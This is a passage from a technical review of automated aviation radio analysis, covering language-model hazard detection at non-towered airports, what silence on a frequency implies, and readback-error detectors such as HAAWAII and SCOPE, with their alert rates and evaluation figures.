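| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 63 | 10 of 31 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 of 63 | 2 of 31 |
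| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 63 | 2 of 31 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 63 | 0 of 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 of 63 | 0 of 31 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 of 63 | 0 of 31 |

Qwen, a small model that can run on a single computer, did about as well as the best commercial model. But the researchers tried six ways of prompting each model and picked the best using the same 94 scenarios, which makes the results look better than they would on new scenarios. The prompt mattered a great deal for some models. Mistral was right in 90.4% of cases when it reasoned step by step without examples, but in only 36.2% when it also received six examples.

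The scenarios are also easier than real radio traffic. The researchers told GPT-4o to write scenarios of no more than ten calls, lasting under 90 seconds, although one published scenario has twelve calls. In it, a pilot announces a "traffic conflict on final" and another then reports a "near midair", so a model could find the danger by looking for those words. At Half Moon Bay, the model had to find the conflict among dozens of calls over half an hour, and nobody on the radio called it a near collision.

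Darrell and colleagues also converted the transcripts to synthetic speech, added white noise and transcribed the result with Whisper. The three smaller models performed fairly well, and Qwen's results hardly changed. But clear synthetic voices with added white noise lack much of what makes CTAF audio difficult, such as clipped callsigns, missing high frequencies and two pilots talking at once. The researchers say the scores do not show how the method would perform in real use.

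Even if Qwen's error rates held up on real traffic, most of its alarms would probably be false. Two-thirds of the test scenarios were dangerous, but real conflicts are much rarer. If 10 out of 1,000 recordings contained a conflict, Qwen would find nearly all of them and also flag about 64 normal recordings. A safety analyst could reasonably listen to 74 recordings to find 10 conflicts. But a pilot who received the same warnings in flight might start to ignore them, because about six out of seven would be false.

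## What a system can conclude when no call is heard

Silence on a CTAF may mean that no aircraft is nearby. It may also mean that an aircraft is there and the system has not received its call. A missing call is an announcement or reply that the system expected but did not receive, whatever the reason, and most of the possible reasons leave the same empty recording:

| Explanation for silence | What a working receiver picks up | What could reveal it |
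|---|---|---|
| No aircraft | Nothing | ADS-B, radar and cameras, if they show nothing either |
| Aircraft has no radio | Nothing | ADS-B, radar or cameras |
| Pilot chose not to speak | Nothing | ADS-B, radar or cameras |
| Failed radio | Usually nothing, sometimes a carrier without a voice | ADS-B, radar or cameras |
| Pilot on the wrong frequency | Nothing on this channel | A receiver on the other frequency |
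| Terrain or buildings in the way | Nothing, or part of a call | A receiver at another site |
| Blocked transmission | A whistle or garbled speech | A detector for overlapping carriers |
| Stuck microphone | A continuous carrier, often with cockpit noise | A timer on the carrier |
| System discarded the call | The whole call | A log of what each stage received and passed on |

The last three leave evidence in the system's own equipment. A blocked transmission at least shows that somebody called. A stuck microphone can cover every other call, so the system should treat the frequency as unusable until the frequency clears.

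The audio gives little or no help with the others. ADS-B may show that an aircraft is there, but not why its pilot is silent. The reason hardly matters for keeping clear of the aircraft, but it matters for warning the pilot, who may still be listening if they chose not to speak but won't hear a call if they are on the wrong frequency.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which publishes pilots' accounts without verifying them, gives an example in *Non-Towered Airport Hazards* (2025). The crew of a DC-3 announced their takeoff, lined up, and found a Cessna on final approach to the opposite end of the runway. They called the Cessna three times and got no answer, and the captain steered off the runway to get out of its way. The instructor and student in the Cessna were on the wrong frequency.

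In *Training and Safety Tip*, Dubois describes flying into a busy non-towered airport with a portable radio and a temporary transmit switch. The radio had worked in a test, but in flight Dubois pressed the old switch out of habit, and nobody received the calls. According to SKYbrary's *Loss of Communication* (2025), the most common cause of communication failure is crews mishandling their equipment.

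### The collision at Caboolture

On July 28, 2023, two light aircraft collided about 130 feet above Caboolture Airfield in Queensland, Australia, killing both people in one of them. A Piper Pawnee was about to land on runway 06 when a Cessna taxied across in front of it. The Pawnee's pilot abandoned the landing and climbed into the path of a Jabiru taking off from the crossing runway 11. Trees between the runways had hidden the two aircraft from each other.

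The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded in *Midair collision involving Jabiru J430, VH-EDJ, and Piper PA-25-235* (2025) that the Jabiru's pilot probably could neither transmit nor hear calls. The Cessna's pilot had turned the radio down to concentrate on engine checks and missed the Pawnee's announcements.

Investigators could not establish whether the Jabiru's pilot had announced the takeoff. Two witnesses reported hearing a takeoff call, but seven others, including the Pawnee's pilot, did not remember one. The crash had damaged the radio too badly for investigators to tell whether it had been working.

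Nobody recorded the frequency at Caboolture, but a recorder at Caloundra, 32 km away, covered the same frequency. It picked up nothing from aircraft on the ground at Caboolture around the time of the accident. It caught one of the Pawnee pilot's last four position calls in full and part of the other three. A system relying on this recorder would have had no sign of the Jabiru or the Cessna, although the Cessna's pilot reported making a taxi call.

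### Which calls pilots have to make

At a non-towered airport in the United States, an aircraft that makes no radio calls may be following the rules. The FAA's June 2023 advisory circular for these airports recommends the usual CTAF calls but states that its contents do not have the force of law.

The circular's wording is not entirely consistent. One paragraph says that CTAF procedures "are required" for aircraft with radios. Another warns that failing to communicate "could be considered careless and reckless", and federal regulations prohibit careless or reckless flying. The circular creates no legal duty to make a particular call, but a pilot who has a working radio and stays silent may be held accountable after a near miss.

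Airplanes generally do not need a two-way radio at these airports, and the circular also covers gliders, balloons and ultralights. Drones in uncontrolled airspace do not have to maintain radio contact with other aircraft either. The FAA's *Services Available to Pilots* warns that some aircraft cannot communicate and that some pilots do not announce themselves.

Australia requires aircraft to have radios at certified airports but not at uncertified ones. Caboolture is uncertified, but its operator required radios there. Pilots with radios must broadcast when they consider it reasonably necessary to avoid a collision. This rule helps little when neither pilot knows about the other.

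A system that treats every recommended call as compulsory will raise many false alarms. In their tests of danger detection, Darrell and colleagues told the language models that pilots must announce each leg of the pattern and that a missing position call counts as a danger. If a receiver picked up each call with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would miss at least one of four calls in 34% of circuits (1 − 0.9⁴), even if the pilot made them all. A system following this rule would flag those normal circuits as dangerous.

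### Near-collisions without a warning

The ATSB says that at least one pilot had no warning of the other aircraft in nearly three quarters of the near-collisions reported to it. It also names insufficient communication between pilots as the most common cause of safety incidents near airports without controllers. From 2003 to 2008, the ATSB received reports of 709 occurrences near such airports, including 60 serious incidents and six collisions. Ungermann (2025) reported that the ATSB had identified an increase in near-collisions and runway incursions near these airports in 2023 and 2024.

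These figures don't measure the chance that a call goes missing. Pilots who receive a call usually keep clear, and those flights never enter the statistics, so missing calls are probably much more common in near-collisions than in ordinary flights. "No prior warning" can also include calls that one pilot made but the other did not receive.

The same ambiguity appears in a British accident report, *Fatal accident involving Discus B, G-DJMD and Standard Cirrus, G-DCTB*. Two gliders collided just before landing from a competition on May 25, 2024. The competition required pilots to report on the downwind leg and on final approach. Nobody heard either pilot do so, but that does not show whether they tried.

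### How the Georgia Tech system treats silence

If an aircraft makes no call for 10 minutes, Sangeetha and colleagues treat its intent as "unknown", and the prediction has to rely on the aircraft's track.

The mean error was 0.583 km for unknown intent and 0.484 km for all other labels, a difference of about 100 metres. The standard deviations were 0.654 and 0.513 km, larger than the means, so accuracy varied greatly in both groups. The "unknown" group may also include calls that the system received but could not interpret, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of hearing no call.

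A wrong label can do more harm than no label. Shuffling the labels raised the mean error by 163 metres, which was more than the gap for aircraft with unknown intent. This comparison is rough because the aircraft with unknown intent were on different flights.

A label based on an old call becomes wrong when the pilot changes plans and the system misses the new announcement. Suppose a pilot announces a landing on runway 8 and two minutes later announces a departure to the north, but someone else's transmission blocks the second call. The system would keep the landing label for another eight minutes, enough time for an aircraft at 90 knots to fly 12 nautical miles.

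Something similar would have happened at Caboolture to a system using the Caloundra recordings. In the last complete call on those recordings, the Pawnee pilot reported being on the downwind leg for runway 06. The pilot announced the abandoned landing about two minutes later, but the recorder did not pick up that call. The system would still have expected a landing while the Pawnee was climbing towards the Jabiru.

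The small effect of a call's age in the Georgia Tech test does not rule this out. Each new call replaces the previous one, so the old calls in the data came mostly from pilots who had announced nothing since and had probably kept to their plans. To test the more dangerous case, in which the system misses a newer call, researchers could delete each aircraft's newest call and measure how much the error rises when the system uses the one before it.

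The "unknown" label applies only to aircraft the system is already tracking. An aircraft with no ADS-B gets no label and no predicted position, whether or not its pilot speaks.

### How much silence lowers the risk

Silence is some evidence that no unseen aircraft is nearby, but its strength depends on how often the system would have received a call from one. Let p be the chance of an unseen aircraft before listening, and r the chance that the system would receive a call if the aircraft were there. If the system receives nothing, Bayes' rule gives

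P(aircraft | silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Take p = 10% as an illustration. If the system receives 70% of calls, the result is 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3%. If it receives only 40%, the result is 0.06 / 0.96, or about 6%:

| Chance of receiving a call | Chance of an unseen aircraft after silence | Cases per 1,000 silent periods |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 70% | 3.2% | 32 |
| 40% | 6.3% | 63 |
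| 0% | 10% | 100 |

A system therefore needs an accurate miss rate before it can treat silence as evidence. If its designers assume that it receives 70% of calls when the true figure is 40%, the risk is twice what the system reports. If the antenna cable comes loose, the system will still report 3%, even though silence then provides no information.

Listening for longer cannot rule out an aircraft that never transmits on the frequency, such as one without a radio. Suppose there is a 10% risk that an unseen aircraft is present, and it should have made three calls by now. If the system had an independent 70% chance of receiving each call, three silences would lower the risk to 0.3%. Now suppose 20% of unseen aircraft never transmit on the frequency, and the system receives 87.5% of calls from the rest. The overall chance of receiving a given call is still 70%, but three silences lower the risk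 only to 2.2%, and further silence barely reduces it.

An airport could estimate r by counting how many arriving aircraft with ADS-B made at least one call that was received. This would probably overestimate r for unseen aircraft, because aircraft without ADS-B are also more likely to lack a radio.

### Checking the channel

The simplest check is to compare the silence with normal traffic. If calls arrive at random at an average of six an hour, the chance of a silent hour is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, so an hour of silence suggests a fault. If there is normally one call every five hours, as there might be at night, the chance of a silent hour is 82%, so the check is almost useless.

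An airline crew made this mistake in another account that NASA ASRS published. They were approaching through cloud after midnight, with the tower closed, and had tuned the wrong frequency. Nobody replied to their position reports, but the silence did not seem odd at that hour. When they came out of the cloud, they saw snow ploughs on the runway and abandoned the landing. The airport's weather broadcast had mentioned snow removal, but they had thought it might be out of date.

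A more direct test is to listen for a known transmission. The FAA says many airports now have automated stations that offer radio checks on the advisory frequency. A system that hears one of these transmissions has a working receiver on the right channel, but it might still miss a weak signal from an aircraft 10 miles away.

A second receiver at another site could pick up calls that terrain blocked from the first. If the two receivers missed calls independently in the example above, the chance of receiving a call from a given aircraft would rise from 70% to 79%. Adding more receivers could not raise it above 80%, because the other 20% of aircraft do not transmit on that frequency.

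Some aircraft that are not heard may be transmitting on another frequency. The FAA lists eight frequencies for airports without a tower, all between 122.7 and 123.075 MHz, so one software radio could record them all at once. A call that named the right airport on the wrong frequency would reveal the mistake, but someone would have to transmit on that frequency to warn the pilot.

### Looking for aircraft without radio

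ADS-B can reveal an aircraft even when no radio call is heard from it, but the Pawnee at Caboolture did not have ADS-B. The Jabiru could not receive other aircraft's broadcasts. It had a transponder that could broadcast its position, but investigators found no recorded broadcasts from the flight.

Radar and cameras can detect aircraft that transmit nothing. Both need a clear view, and at an airfield like Caboolture trees and buildings could hide an aircraft on the ground. Security cameras there recorded the collision, but they did not show the Jabiru near the start of its runway because it was too far away. A camera also cannot show whether an aircraft on the downwind leg will land or leave.

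### Reporting "not heard"

Since every method misses some aircraft, a system should distinguish "no call received" from "no traffic". It should also report separately when the receiver may have failed and when the system detected a transmission but could not make out the words. A pilot who knows that a transmission was unreadable could ask for a repeat.

Darrell and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing 10 to 80% of the calls in their artificial transcripts with a placeholder. The three smaller language models generally did worse as more calls disappeared. The researchers write in their text that losing whole calls was not always more harmful than losing scattered words, but in a figure caption they write that it was much more harmful at every rate.

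The placeholder made the task easier than it would be with real silence, because it indicated that somebody had spoken. A detector could supply such a marker for a blocked transmission, but not for a pilot on the wrong frequency. Aircraft without radios appeared in these transcripts only when other pilots mentioned them, so the models could not detect one that nobody had mentioned.

A "not heard" message also doesn't show a pilot where to look. The ATSB cites research in which a visual search was about eight times as effective when pilots knew about the other aircraft and where to look. "Not heard" is still safer than "no traffic", which could lead a pilot to stop looking.

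## Checking readbacks automatically

Controllers have to catch instructions that pilots read back wrongly, but they miss some. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) cites studies from the early 1990s in which controllers of cruising traffic caught about 90% of wrong readbacks, tower controllers 63% and approach controllers 50%. Software that compares each instruction with the pilot's reply could catch some of the errors controllers miss.

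### Comparing an instruction with its reply

The software first pairs each instruction with its readback by looking for the next call from the instructed aircraft, which may not be the next call on the frequency. It then extracts the callsign, command and value from both transmissions and compares them field by field. Comparing the words directly would not work, because a controller may say "speed bird two zero zero zero" and the pilot "speed bird two thousand".

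Chung works through a correct exchange and a wrong one. The correct one is the Prague pilot's shortened readback of the ground frequency. In the wrong one, a controller clears an easyJet flight to descend to flight level 110, and the pilot reads back 130:

| Field | Prague instruction | Prague readback | easyJet instruction | easyJet readback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign | CSA 6BC | 6BC | Easy 6941 | Easy 6941 |
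| Command | Contact | Not stated | Descend | Descending |
| Value | 121.9 | 121.9 | Flight level 110 | Flight level 130 |

The software should accept the Prague readback, because the frequency matches and the pilot only shortened the rest. It should report the easyJet readback, because the levels differ.

Developers have to decide which differences between an instruction and its readback to accept. Helmke and colleagues let pilots repeat items in a different order, or say "speed" where the controller said "reduce". The European project HAAWAII and the international federation of controllers' associations had decided to count a missing unit, such as "flight level" or "knots", as an error. But in recordings from three air traffic services, pilots left out the unit in 26 to 42% of transmissions, so this rule would have produced at least one alert a minute.

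The text alone can't show whether the easyJet pilot said 130 or the recogniser transcribed 110 as 130. Helmke and colleagues suggest running more than one recogniser and raising an alert only if all of them extract the same commands. The software could also use the recogniser's confidence, or compare the commands with surveillance data. Surveillance would eventually show the aircraft levelling off 2,000 feet too high, but by then the controller could no longer correct the pilot straight away.

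The software also has to follow the rest of the exchange. In one of Helmke and colleagues' examples, a Lufthansa pilot asks for flight level 380, is cleared to 370 and reads back 380. The display shows a yellow warning, which disappears if the controller corrects the pilot. If no correction follows within some seconds, the warning turns red. If no readback arrives within a set time, such as 30 seconds, the software reports it as missing. Pilots may also answer with "say again" or a question, and sometimes the wrong aircraft replies.

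### Why most alerts can be false

Wrong readbacks are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Let e be the share of readbacks that are wrong, d the share of wrong readbacks the software detects, and f the share of correct readbacks it flags by mistake. Then

Share of alerts that are real = e × d / [e × d + (1 − e) × f]

If 1% of 10,000 readbacks are wrong, software that detects 80% of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the correct ones will raise 80 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only about one alert in seven will be real.

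Published error rates vary, partly because researchers define an error differently. The studies that Helmke and colleagues cite range from fewer than one communication in a hundred to one in sixteen. Jameel and Helmke (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, give 1 to 4%. With the same detector, 10,000 readbacks would produce:

| Wrong readbacks | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
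|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 4% | 320 | 480 | 40% |
| 1 in 16 | 500 | 469 | 52% |

Many of the true alerts would flag errors that controllers had already noticed. At an error rate of 1%, a controller of cruising traffic who catches 90% of errors misses 10 errors in every 10,000 readbacks. The detector would find about 8 of those, so only one alert in 72 would correctly flag an error the controller had missed. For an approach controller who catches half the errors, the figure would be one in 14. Both figures assume that the software and the controller miss errors independently. If noise makes the same readbacks hard for both, the software would help less.

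In this field, "false alarm rate" can mean either the share of correct readbacks that are flagged or the share of alerts that are false. In the example above, the first is 5% and the second is 86%. Helmke and colleagues use the second meaning. HAAWAII's goal was to detect at least half of all readback errors with no more than 10% of alerts being false, because controllers would probably start to ignore a less reliable system.

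### The HAAWAII trials

HAAWAII tested a detector on real errors in recordings from Icelandic en-route airspace. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues) used 7.7 hours of speech from summer 2020, with about 2,200 exchanges, 87 of which contained a readback error.

The detector compares the extracted commands using hand-written rules, and a language model then confirms or rejects each wrong readback that the rules flag. In a presentation published by SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, the project said that 87 real errors were not enough for training. The researchers therefore created 129,000 artificial pairs of instructions and readbacks, 79,000 of which contained an invented error. They trained the model on 103,200 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation.

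To find out where the mistakes came from, the researchers also ran the rules on human transcripts, and on commands that people had annotated by hand:

| Input and method | Errors found, of 87 | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations, rules | 84 | 19 | 18% |
| Human transcripts, rules | 82 | 113 | 58% |
| Automatic transcripts, rules | 72 | 163 | 69% |
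| Automatic transcripts, language model | 37 | 133 | 78% |
| Automatic transcripts, both methods | 71 | 145 | 67% |

The combined detector found 82% of the errors, which Chung cites as a detection rate above 80%. But it also flagged about 7% of the error-free exchanges, so two out of three alerts were false.

Extracting the commands caused more false alerts than transcribing the speech did. The rules raised 113 false alerts with human transcripts, and automatic transcription added another 50. In one case, a controller told a flight to cross the point RAPAX at 08:38 or later. The software missed this restriction in the instruction and misread it in the pilot's correct reply.

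The 82% probably overstates how well the detector catches a wrong number. About half of the 87 errors were missing readbacks. The software may report a missing readback when it fails to understand a pilot's reply, so poor recognition lowers the score less for these errors. The researchers found the 87 errors by searching the exchanges automatically and then checking the candidates by hand, so the total leaves out any error the search missed.

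The language model detected 98.1% of the errors in artificial validation data but only 43% of the real errors in the Icelandic recordings. Part of the gap is due to the missing readbacks, which the model was not designed to find.

In a second trial in May 2022, six Icelandic controllers played both roles in 76 exchanges, 51 of which contained a deliberate error. The combined detector, again using automatic transcripts, found 42 of the errors (82%) and raised 6 false alerts. False alerts made up 13% of all alerts, a much smaller share than on real traffic, but only because two-thirds of the readbacks were wrong. The detector flagged 6 of the 25 correct readbacks (24%), compared with about 7% of error-free exchanges in the real recordings.

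Helmke and colleagues counted errors strictly according to the rules, and they note that controllers would not want an alert for every one. A pilot who reads back the wrong frequency will usually correct the mistake or call again, but a wrong flight level may need immediate action. They want to test the detector with controllers in simulations before deciding which errors to report.

### Software compared with people

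Pilmannová, Kalanin and Schmidt's *Incorrect Read-back Detection in Air Traffic Control* (2024) describes research towards a tool that would alert controllers to wrong readbacks in standard phraseology. According to Chung, people in this study judged 95.6% of readbacks correctly and the automatic system only 59.9%. Chung describes the system as a cascade that worked from automatic transcripts, but does not say whether the errors were real or invented, or how many alerts were false.

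The accuracy figures can't supply that missing information, because they depend on how many readbacks in the test were wrong. If half were wrong, 59.9% is only slightly better than guessing. In real traffic where 1% of readbacks were wrong, software that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate. Even so, the software was much less accurate than people, which suggests that it was far from ready to assist a controller.

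### Noise in either half of the exchange

Noise harms readback checking more than most other uses, because the software has to interpret two transmissions correctly. If it correctly interprets 92% of the commands controllers give and 85% of the commands pilots read back, and the errors are independent, it interprets both sides correctly in only 78% of exchanges.

The software can also raise a false alert when it misunderstands either the controller or the pilot, so its error rates for the two add up. In 2021, Helmke and colleagues calculated the effect of extracting a wrong command from 0.6% of controllers' instructions and 2% of pilots' readbacks. The software would then make a mistake in about 2.6% of exchanges. If pilots read back 2% of instructions incorrectly, 62% of alerts would be false. To meet the project's goal of 10%, the software's two error rates would have to total less than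 about 0.2%.

Pilots' speech makes checking readbacks especially difficult. In the Icelandic recordings, the rules extracted 92.3% of commands correctly from automatic transcripts of controllers' speech, but only 71.3% from those of pilots' speech. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*, Helmke calls readback checking the "king's discipline" of the field because it depends on understanding pilots' noisy speech.

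A recognition error can also hide a wrong readback. If the controller says 110 and the easyJet pilot reads back 130, but the recogniser writes 110 for the pilot, the two levels match and the software raises no alert. The same happens if the recogniser transcribes the pilot correctly but writes 130 for the controller.

Random recognition errors create many more mismatches than they hide. Suppose the recogniser changes one digit in 2% of pilots' values. In 10,000 readbacks, 100 of them wrong, this would cause about 198 false alerts. It would hide one of the 100 wrong readbacks only if it happened to change the wrong digit to the correct one, which would probably not happen even once.

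### Recognisers that expect a correct readback

A recogniser that is given the controller's instruction can hide readback errors much more often, because the instruction makes it more likely to output the correct digit even when the pilot said a different one. Almost all readbacks are correct, so a language model trained on such exchanges learns that the readback usually repeats the instruction.

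Suppose a correct readback of 110 is 500 times as common as one that replaces 110 with 130. A pilot mistakenly says 130 over a noisy radio, and the sound fits 130 fifty times as well as 110. The recogniser combines these ratios and favours 110 by ten to one, so it transcribes the correct readback instead of the pilot's mistake.

This kind of correction lowers the average word error rate (WER), because the expectation is right in nearly every exchange. It fails mainly when the pilot makes a mistake, which is when the checker needs an accurate transcript. Developers who choose the recogniser with the lowest WER could therefore get a worse readback checker.

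HAAWAII deliberately uses expectations from the controller's instruction and the list of aircraft on the radar to recognise callsigns. If a pilot says "speed bird two alfa four" and the only similar flight is BAW3A4, the software identifies the speaker as BAW3A4, but with lower confidence. This repairs many recognition errors, but it could also hide a pilot's mistake. In one of the three errors that the rules missed even with human annotations, the pilot clearly said a callsign that did not exist in the airspace.

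None of the trials described here measured how often a recogniser turns a wrong readback into a correct one. The closest evidence is from Iceland, where switching from human to automatic transcripts reduced the errors found by the rules from 82 to 72. Such corrections could explain some of that drop, but so could garbled callsigns or missing words. Chung's model did transcribe the easyJet pilot's 130 correctly, so a speech language model does not always make this mistake.

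Researchers could measure the effect by transcribing recordings of wrong readbacks with and without the instruction as context, and counting how often the context changes the wrong value to the right one. Until they do, it is safer to transcribe the readback without giving the recogniser the instruction.

### SCOPE

The system in *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) avoids the problem in testing by starting from human transcripts. Trained controllers transcribed real exchanges from airports and control sectors across China. Real errors were scarce, so the researchers made them by altering correct readbacks. They changed an important value, removed a required item, or used non-standard wording.

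The system works in three steps:

1. A small classifier labels the exchange as correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard. If the exchange is too unlike the training data, it marks it as unknown, which should catch questions and other calls that are not readbacks.
2. The software finds similar exchanges in the training data, up to four for each label.
3. A large language model, Qwen3-14B, receives these examples and the classifier's label. It identifies the intention and the important values in both transmissions, compares them and chooses the final label.

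SCOPE correctly labelled 91.05% of 1,140 test exchanges, compared with 87.02% for the small classifier alone. The language model helped most with incorrect readbacks, raising the number correctly labelled from 194 to 244 of 268. Incorrect readbacks are the hardest to find because a readback with one wrong digit looks almost identical to a correct one.

The accuracy does not show how many false alerts SCOPE would raise. Only 48% of the test exchanges were correct readbacks, far fewer than in real traffic, and mistaking one type of error for another also lowers the score. Deng and colleagues also report recall for high-risk instructions, but it equals the accuracy in every category, so it is probably an average over all the labels rather than the share of errors that SCOPE caught.

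SCOPE also explains each label and proposes a corrected readback. In one example, a controller gives Air China flight 118 a heading of 330, and the pilot reads back "30" and gives the flight number as 1118. The explanation includes both mistakes, so a controller would know what to correct without replaying the call. The software produces the corrected readback by moving the callsign to the end of the controller's instruction.

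Two commercial language models rated the accuracy of the explanations at 4.66 and 4.81 out of 5. Controllers did not rate the explanations, so it is unclear whether they would find them useful while handling traffic. Some would probably distract them. For example, SCOPE flags one readback with the right frequency and callsign because the pilot gave them in a non-standard order.

An explanation can also sound convincing when the transcript is wrong. In another example, the controller addresses flight CHH 7566 and the readback ends with "CHH 75". Deng and colleagues think software probably cut off the end of the call, but SCOPE still attributes an incorrect flight number to the pilot. A controller would need to hear the recording to know that the pilot had done nothing wrong.

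Because the full model may be too slow for live use, Deng and colleagues also tested a smaller one, which took 3.17 seconds per exchange and was 88.07% accurate. They argue that it could still produce a warning before the aircraft fully responds.

### Checking exchanges against formal rules

*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, from August 2026, uses a language model only to turn transcripts into facts. A separate program then checks these facts against written rules. The rule for a descent is

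G (descend(a, ℓ) → F≤30 readback(a, ℓ))

Here a is the aircraft and ℓ is the level. G means that the rule applies throughout the recording, and F≤30 means "at some point in the next 30 seconds". So whenever a controller tells aircraft a to descend to level ℓ, a matching readback must follow within 30 seconds. Until the time is up, the program treats the result as undecided. Other rules use surveillance data to check whether the aircraft actually descends, or whether it enters a runway without permission.

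The researchers tested the monitor on three busy hours of tower traffic from the TartanAviation recordings of Allegheny County. An adapted version of Whisper transcribed the audio. People who had not seen the monitor's output listened to the same hours and found 12 real violations, mainly involving readbacks:

| Language model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Typical time per transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
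| Larger (27 billion weights) | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.6 s |
| Smaller (7 billion weights) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.3 s |

With the larger model, the monitor found 11 of the 12 violations and raised about 3 false alerts, or one an hour. The smaller model found 8 and raised about 6 false alerts. The researchers recommend the smaller one for live use because it is faster. But 1.6 seconds is short compared with the 30 seconds the rule allows for a readback, so the more accurate model might be better for this task.

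These results are much better than HAAWAII's, but they are based on very few errors. For a detection rate of 11 out of 12, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 99%. The researchers also tried five language model configurations on the same three hours, so the best score is likely to be partly luck. The traffic came from a single airport, and Bashyam, Blatt and Klakow (2023), in *Enabling Noisy Label Usage for Out-of-Airspace Data in Read-Back Error Detection*, warn that models trained on one or a few airspaces may fail in another.

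The researchers also created 1,495 artificial situations, for example by removing a readback or delaying it past the deadline. The monitor gave the correct result in all of them. This test started from facts that were already correct, so it shows that the rules work as intended but not that the system can interpret radio speech correctly.

When the monitor finds a violation, it reports the rule, the time and the facts it relied on. A controller might see that a flight was told to descend to flight level 120 and that no matching readback came within 30 seconds. This report follows directly from the rule, unlike the explanations that SCOPE's language model writes, so a person can check each fact against the recording.

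The facts can still be wrong or incomplete. The monitor discards transmissions that it can't interpret or match to an aircraft. If it discards an instruction, it doesn't check for a readback, so it can't detect a wrong one. If it discards a readback, it reports the readback as missing even if the pilot gave it correctly.

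## Judging whether a system is safe enough for its use

Whether a system is safe enough depends on which errors it makes, when it makes them and who is likely to notice. A readback checker that occasionally misses an error could be good enough for an investigator reviewing recordings, but not for a controller who relies on it to catch every error.

### What an average leaves out

A system's average error rate can fall while its most important errors remain. At Daytona Beach, extra training data lowered the word error rate, but the system didn't get more callsigns right.

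An average accuracy figure also doesn't show when errors happen. Suppose a system gets 98% of a day's 2,000 calls right. It might make 18 errors in the 1,800 calls during quieter periods (1%) and 22 in the 200 calls of the busiest hour (11%). Errors probably cluster in busy periods because people speak faster and are more likely to transmit over each other. Controllers also have the least time to check the output during these periods.

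Rare errors are hard to measure. If a system makes no dangerous error in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) gives the targets that European safety assessors use. Air traffic management should cause less than one serious incident per million flight hours and less than one accident per billion. In one of the trials the paper describes, 12 controllers used speech recognition for 14 hours in total. Even if nothing serious went wrong, that would only show a rate below about one incident every five hours. Each hour of a controller's work covers many flight hours, but far too few for such a trial to show that the system meets the targets. Developers therefore also need to analyse what each kind of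 failure could lead to.

In the same trial, controllers corrected only about half of the software's errors. They handled simulated arrivals at Vienna while the software extracted their commands and filled in the label beside each aircraft on the radar display. If a controller did not respond within ten seconds, the software accepted its own values. The software missed or got wrong 7.5% of the commands. After the controllers' corrections, 219 of 6,400 commands (3.4%) were wrong or missing in the labels.

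But when controllers entered everything by mouse, 617 of 6,320 commands (9.8%) were wrong or missing. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues give this rate as 11.6%, which does not match their own counts. Either way, controllers with the software left fewer errors than those without it, and the time they spent on mouse input fell from 12,700 seconds to 405. The comparison doesn't separate missing entries from wrong ones, which are harder to notice because a wrong altitude looks just like a right one.

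### Weighing errors by their consequences

In August 2026 Chang and colleagues published a way to score systems by how much their errors matter. They asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss each kind of information, and turned the answers into weights. Callsigns, runways and altitudes have a weight of 1.0, headings 0.8, conditions 0.5, speeds and frequencies 0.4, and the name of the station to contact 0.2. The score for each action in an instruction is

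Score = exp[Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ]

where wᵢ is the weight of an item, mᵢ is 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001. Correct items add almost nothing to the sum, so the score is roughly ε raised to the share of the weight that the model missed. In one example, a model writes flight level 250 instead of 240. It still has 68% of the weight right, but its score is only 0.02, because the correct items cannot make up for the wrong altitude. Writing "singapore tower" instead of "singapore ground" leaves 92% of the weight right and gives a score of 0.39.

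The researchers tested eight language models on written transcripts of 500 real instructions, without giving them examples. F1 here is the ordinary score, which treats all items alike:

| Model | F1 (rank) | Consequence score (rank) | Instructions entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.737 (1) | 0.541 (1) | 44.2% |
| gpt-5.1 | 0.720 (2) | 0.451 (3) | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 (3) | 0.487 (2) | 41.4% |
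| gpt-4o-mini | 0.647 (4) | 0.338 (6) | 25.8% |
| qwen-plus | 0.644 (5) | 0.343 (5) | 27.8% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 0.634 (6) | 0.431 (4) | 36.2% |
| qwen3-14b | 0.546 (7) | 0.255 (7) | 19.6% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.308 (8) | 0.109 (8) | 8.0% |

A developer who went by F1 would choose gpt-4o-mini over claude-haiku-4.5, although the second gets about ten more instructions in every hundred entirely right.

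Chang and colleagues emphasise that the consequence scores are much lower than F1, but their formula produces low scores by design, so the gap alone doesn't prove that F1 overstates safety. Better evidence comes from controllers, who rated how acceptable 200 of the outputs were. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the consequence score and 0.44 with F1. A simple weighted average reached 0.59, so the weights account for much of the improvement and the formula for the rest.

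The low scores also partly reflect unfamiliar labelling rules. Models often had the right heading but put it in a neighbouring field. When the prompt included rules and examples, four of the models recovered 77% of headings exactly, up from 21%, and 54% of conditions, up from 19%. Ordinary training also raised qwen3-8b's consequence score from 0.109 to 0.515, and training that penalised errors in important items more heavily raised it to 0.686. After this second kind of training, the model still got only 58.4% of instructions entirely right.

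A second test asked models to judge 1,000 artificial readbacks:

| Risk level | Type of readback | Number |
|---|---|---|
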